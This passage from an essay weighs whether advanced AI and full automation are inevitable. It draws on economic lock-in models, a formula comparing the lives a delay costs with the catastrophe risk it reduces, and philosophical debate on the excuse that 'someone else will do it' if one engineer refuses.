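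With these payoffs, a technology wins for good once it is four adopters ahead. At the start, each technology has a 50% chance of winning. If the first adopter prefers A, A's chance rises to 62.5%, and if the second does too, it rises to 75%. Once A has won, another adopter makes no difference. Changing the result also gets more expensive as A's lead grows. When A leads four to nil, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 is enough to make someone who prefers B choose B, but at eight to nil the subsidy has to be more than 5.

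The winner may also be the worse technology. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis discuss an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. He chooses A, and so does everyone after him. But B's payoff rises faster with adoption. If payoffs depend on the final number of users, any group of more than thirty would have been better off with B.

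Liebowitz and Margolis think markets rarely stay stuck with a technology when people know of a better one that is worth switching to. Someone who knew that another technology would be better could buy the rights to it, pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money from later users. They accept that old decisions have lasting effects, and that people sometimes regret choices whose drawbacks nobody could have known at the time.

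Video recorders are a popular example of lock-in, because many people believe that Sony's Betamax was better than VHS and lost through bad luck. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the technical differences were mostly trivial, except that VHS cassettes were larger and could record for longer, which buyers wanted. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Despite this early lead, VHS was outselling Betamax within months of launching there. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior technologies had no empirical support in private markets, although less was known about other settings.

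This is a good reason to doubt that a small subsidy at the right moment can redirect a whole industry. It is less reassuring about AI, because investors will rescue a better technology only if its buyers will pay for it. Suppose employers slightly prefer AI that replaces workers, but workers would lose their livelihoods to it. Employers are the buyers, so the AI they prefer may win out even if it harms everyone else more than it benefits employers.

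Lock-in also seems more likely in politics than among AI products. A business can often switch quickly from one company's model to another's. But if a few companies came to own most of the systems that did the world's work, they could spend heavily to oppose laws that would spread ownership more widely.

### What delay costs

Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to produce cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. Keller objects that they give no evidence for this, but agrees that slowing progress does harm and worries about the children who will die. Keller expects the Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, to fight self-driving cars, and thinks people will remember such fights mainly for the deaths the delay caused.

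About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If self-driving cars could eventually prevent 80% of those deaths, each year of delay in adopting them everywhere would lead to nearly a million more deaths.

Delay could also save lives if it made a catastrophe less likely. Let L be the number of lives that advanced AI would save each year, and N the number of people a catastrophe would kill. A delay of t years saves lives on balance if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than

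L·t/N.

Suppose AI would save 10 million lives a year and a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people. A one-year delay would then save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by about 0.12 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent 60 million deaths a year, which is nearly all of them, the reduction needed would be only 0.73 points.

In the formula, the value of a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk from AI, not on how large that risk is. Even if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay may not lower that chance, and may raise it, if developers do no useful safety work in that time or a careless competitor catches up. AI might also protect people from other dangers, which was Bostrom's reason for wanting superintelligence early. If those dangers have a 0.2% chance of killing everyone each year, and AI would remove them,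 a year's delay has to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.2 percentage points more to be worthwhile. However, the formula leaves out future generations, and including them would favor delay, because they would lose far more from human extinction than from waiting a year.

The harm from delay also depends on which technology people delay. Few people would die because a robot that cleans hotel rooms arrived a year later. Keller wants self-driving cars and other life-saving technology to spread faster, and that doesn't require automating every job. The cures that Barnett and colleagues hope for are a harder case, because they expect the fastest medical progress to come from automating research.

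### "Someone else will do it"

An engineer who thinks full automation will do great harm might still accept a job that speeds it up, reasoning that somebody else would take it if she didn't. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with young children, badly needs work. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research more eagerly.

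If only consequences matter, George should apparently take the job. His family would have an income, and work on the weapons would go more slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning makes George as responsible for what another chemist would do as for what he does himself. He added that George would have to set aside the convictions he has built his life around whenever other people's plans made that the way to get the best outcome.

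A critic could object that George is protecting his conscience while others suffer for it. If his refusal brought the weapons sooner, their victims would have little reason to admire his integrity. But the example depends on George being able to do the job badly for years without his employer noticing. A real employer might well dismiss him or pressure him into working harder, and he might come to believe in the work.

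Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) observed that most people don't take the excuse very seriously, but that it is hard to challenge for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences. In his example, a hundred bandits come to a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say he has hurt no one, but the villagers have no lunch. Glover's "principle of divisibility" makes each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

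That answers the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter, but not the excuse that someone else will do it. If a bandit stays at home and another takes his place, the villagers lose just as many beans. One reply, from Pomona College's class notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), is that acting unfairly can be wrong even when it makes no difference to anyone else.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers cases in which many people's acts together do harm but no single act seems to. He argues that each person should consider her chance of making a difference. Suppose a company will cancel a project if it can't hire twenty engineers. Most refusals change nothing, but one could end the project, and an engineer who refuses usually can't tell in advance whether hers will.

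The same uncertainty weakens the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. In the earlier labour-market calculation, other people usually make up for only part of the work that a refuser withdraws, so an engineer who says her refusal would make no difference is often exaggerating.

Even if another company would certainly have built a dangerous system, that doesn't excuse the company that did, just as a getaway driver is still guilty if the gang had another driver ready. If two companies build such a system, and each would have built it without the other, both could use this excuse, and nobody would be responsible for something that people did deliberately.

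Drago compares "the incentives made me do it" with "I was just following orders". If anything, the engineer's excuse is weaker, because a soldier who disobeys may go to prison, while an engineer who turns down one AI company can probably find another good job. Still, engineers can fairly consider how likely they are to be replaced when deciding how much to sacrifice. An engineer who would have to move her family across the country if she refused has less reason to refuse if that would delay the project by a day than if it would delay it by a year.

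Barnett and colleagues don't need this excuse, since they think full automation is good. But if other people would soon do the same work, whoever does it first deserves less credit as well as less blame. An engineer who joins Mechanize and brings full automation forward by a day can take credit only for the cures arriving a day sooner. Keller asks people who speed AI up to argue openly that the benefits justify giving society less time to prepare, rather than pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity".

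Glover also thought a refusal could matter by influencing other people, even if it didn't stop the work. In a passage reproduced by Stafforini, he wrote that acts of moral independence help to create a climate with less social pressure. An engineer who resigns may make it easier for the next one to object. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover also considered the danger that people would use this excuse to justify all sorts of terrible behaviour. One possible solution he considered was to keep the reasoning to a few people who understood it, but an AI industry with thousands of employees couldn't do that.

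### Can belief make AI inevitable?

The excuse that advanced AI will come anyway is most dangerous when everyone believes it, because each person then does the work that the others expect someone to do. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti describes how this might happen with superintelligence. An executive who thinks it is coming soon concludes that her company has to build it first. A security official concludes that his country has to beat China. Many safety researchers try to make superintelligence go well without considering whether to prevent it. Drago adds that the belief helps recruit engineers, who may feel less guilty about building something they think nobody can stop.

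Two of the models already described show how such a belief could be self-fulfilling. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, noted that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. If buyers expect technology A to win and want to use whatever wins, they will choose A now, and A will win. Similarly, in the assurance game, if both powers are convinced that the other will build, both build, and each takes the result as proof that it was right.

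But changing a power's beliefs about its rival helps only if that power would hold back when it trusted the rival to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would build AI either way. Belief in inevitability is therefore most harmful among people who are already worried about AI, and matters less among those who would build it anyway.

The computer chip industry offers some evidence that shared expectations can speed up a technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps with target dates, so that the makers of machines, materials and chips could plan to be ready at the same time. Each supplier had a reason to keep to the schedule because it expected the others to. But the companies also had customers who wanted better chips. They stopped publishing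 the roadmap in 2016, as progress became harder.

Psychologists have tested a related idea by giving people arguments against free will and checking whether they behaved worse. An influential 2008 experiment by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler found that people given such arguments cheated more, but later replications mostly failed to find this. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Oliver Genschow and colleagues found that researchers could weaken people's belief in free will, but there was little good evidence that this changed their behaviour. Doubting free will is different from thinking that a particular technology is inevitable, but these results are a reason not to assume that a discouraging argument will change what people do.

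Many confident predictions have also failed. Drago mentions Karl Marx, who thought a workers' revolution was a law of history and wrote a pamphlet to encourage one, but the worldwide revolution never came. In 2001, many people were sure that someone would soon clone a human being. Believing that something is inevitable may help people achieve it, but they still need money, skill and a reason to keep trying.

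Borretti and Drago argue that this belief affects the AI industry, but they don't measure the effect. Researchers could test part of their claim by randomly assigning AI engineers to read a case for or against inevitability, then inviting all of them to sign a real petition for an international treaty. If those who read the case for inevitability signed less often, that would suggest the belief weakens support for restraint, though it wouldn't show how many signatures it takes to change what gets built.
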